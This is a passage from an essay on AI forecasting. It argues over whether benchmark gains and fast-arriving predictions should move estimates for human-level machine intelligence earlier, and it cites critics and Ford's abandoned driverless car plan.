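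Someone who defends later dates could reject even the five years. Nearly every forecast that proved too slow was about a test score or revenue, and she may never have disputed that those would rise quickly. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted fast improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR's best-known graph requires only 50% success and covers only software. A system that is usually right can take a long time to become reliable. In 2016, when prototypes were already driving themselves on public roads, Mark Fields, then head of Ford, promised that cars without steering wheels would be carrying paying passengers by 2021. Ford abandoned the project in 2022.

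Her argument is strong against anyone who infers a date for HLMI directly from benchmark results. It is less convincing as a reason to leave forecasts unchanged, because many of the people who gave late dates also expected machines to take longer to pass the tests. A researcher who thought in 2024 that AI would need thirty years to solve a famous mathematical problem was wrong about what machines could do, and presumably relied on some of the same beliefs to estimate a date for HLMI.
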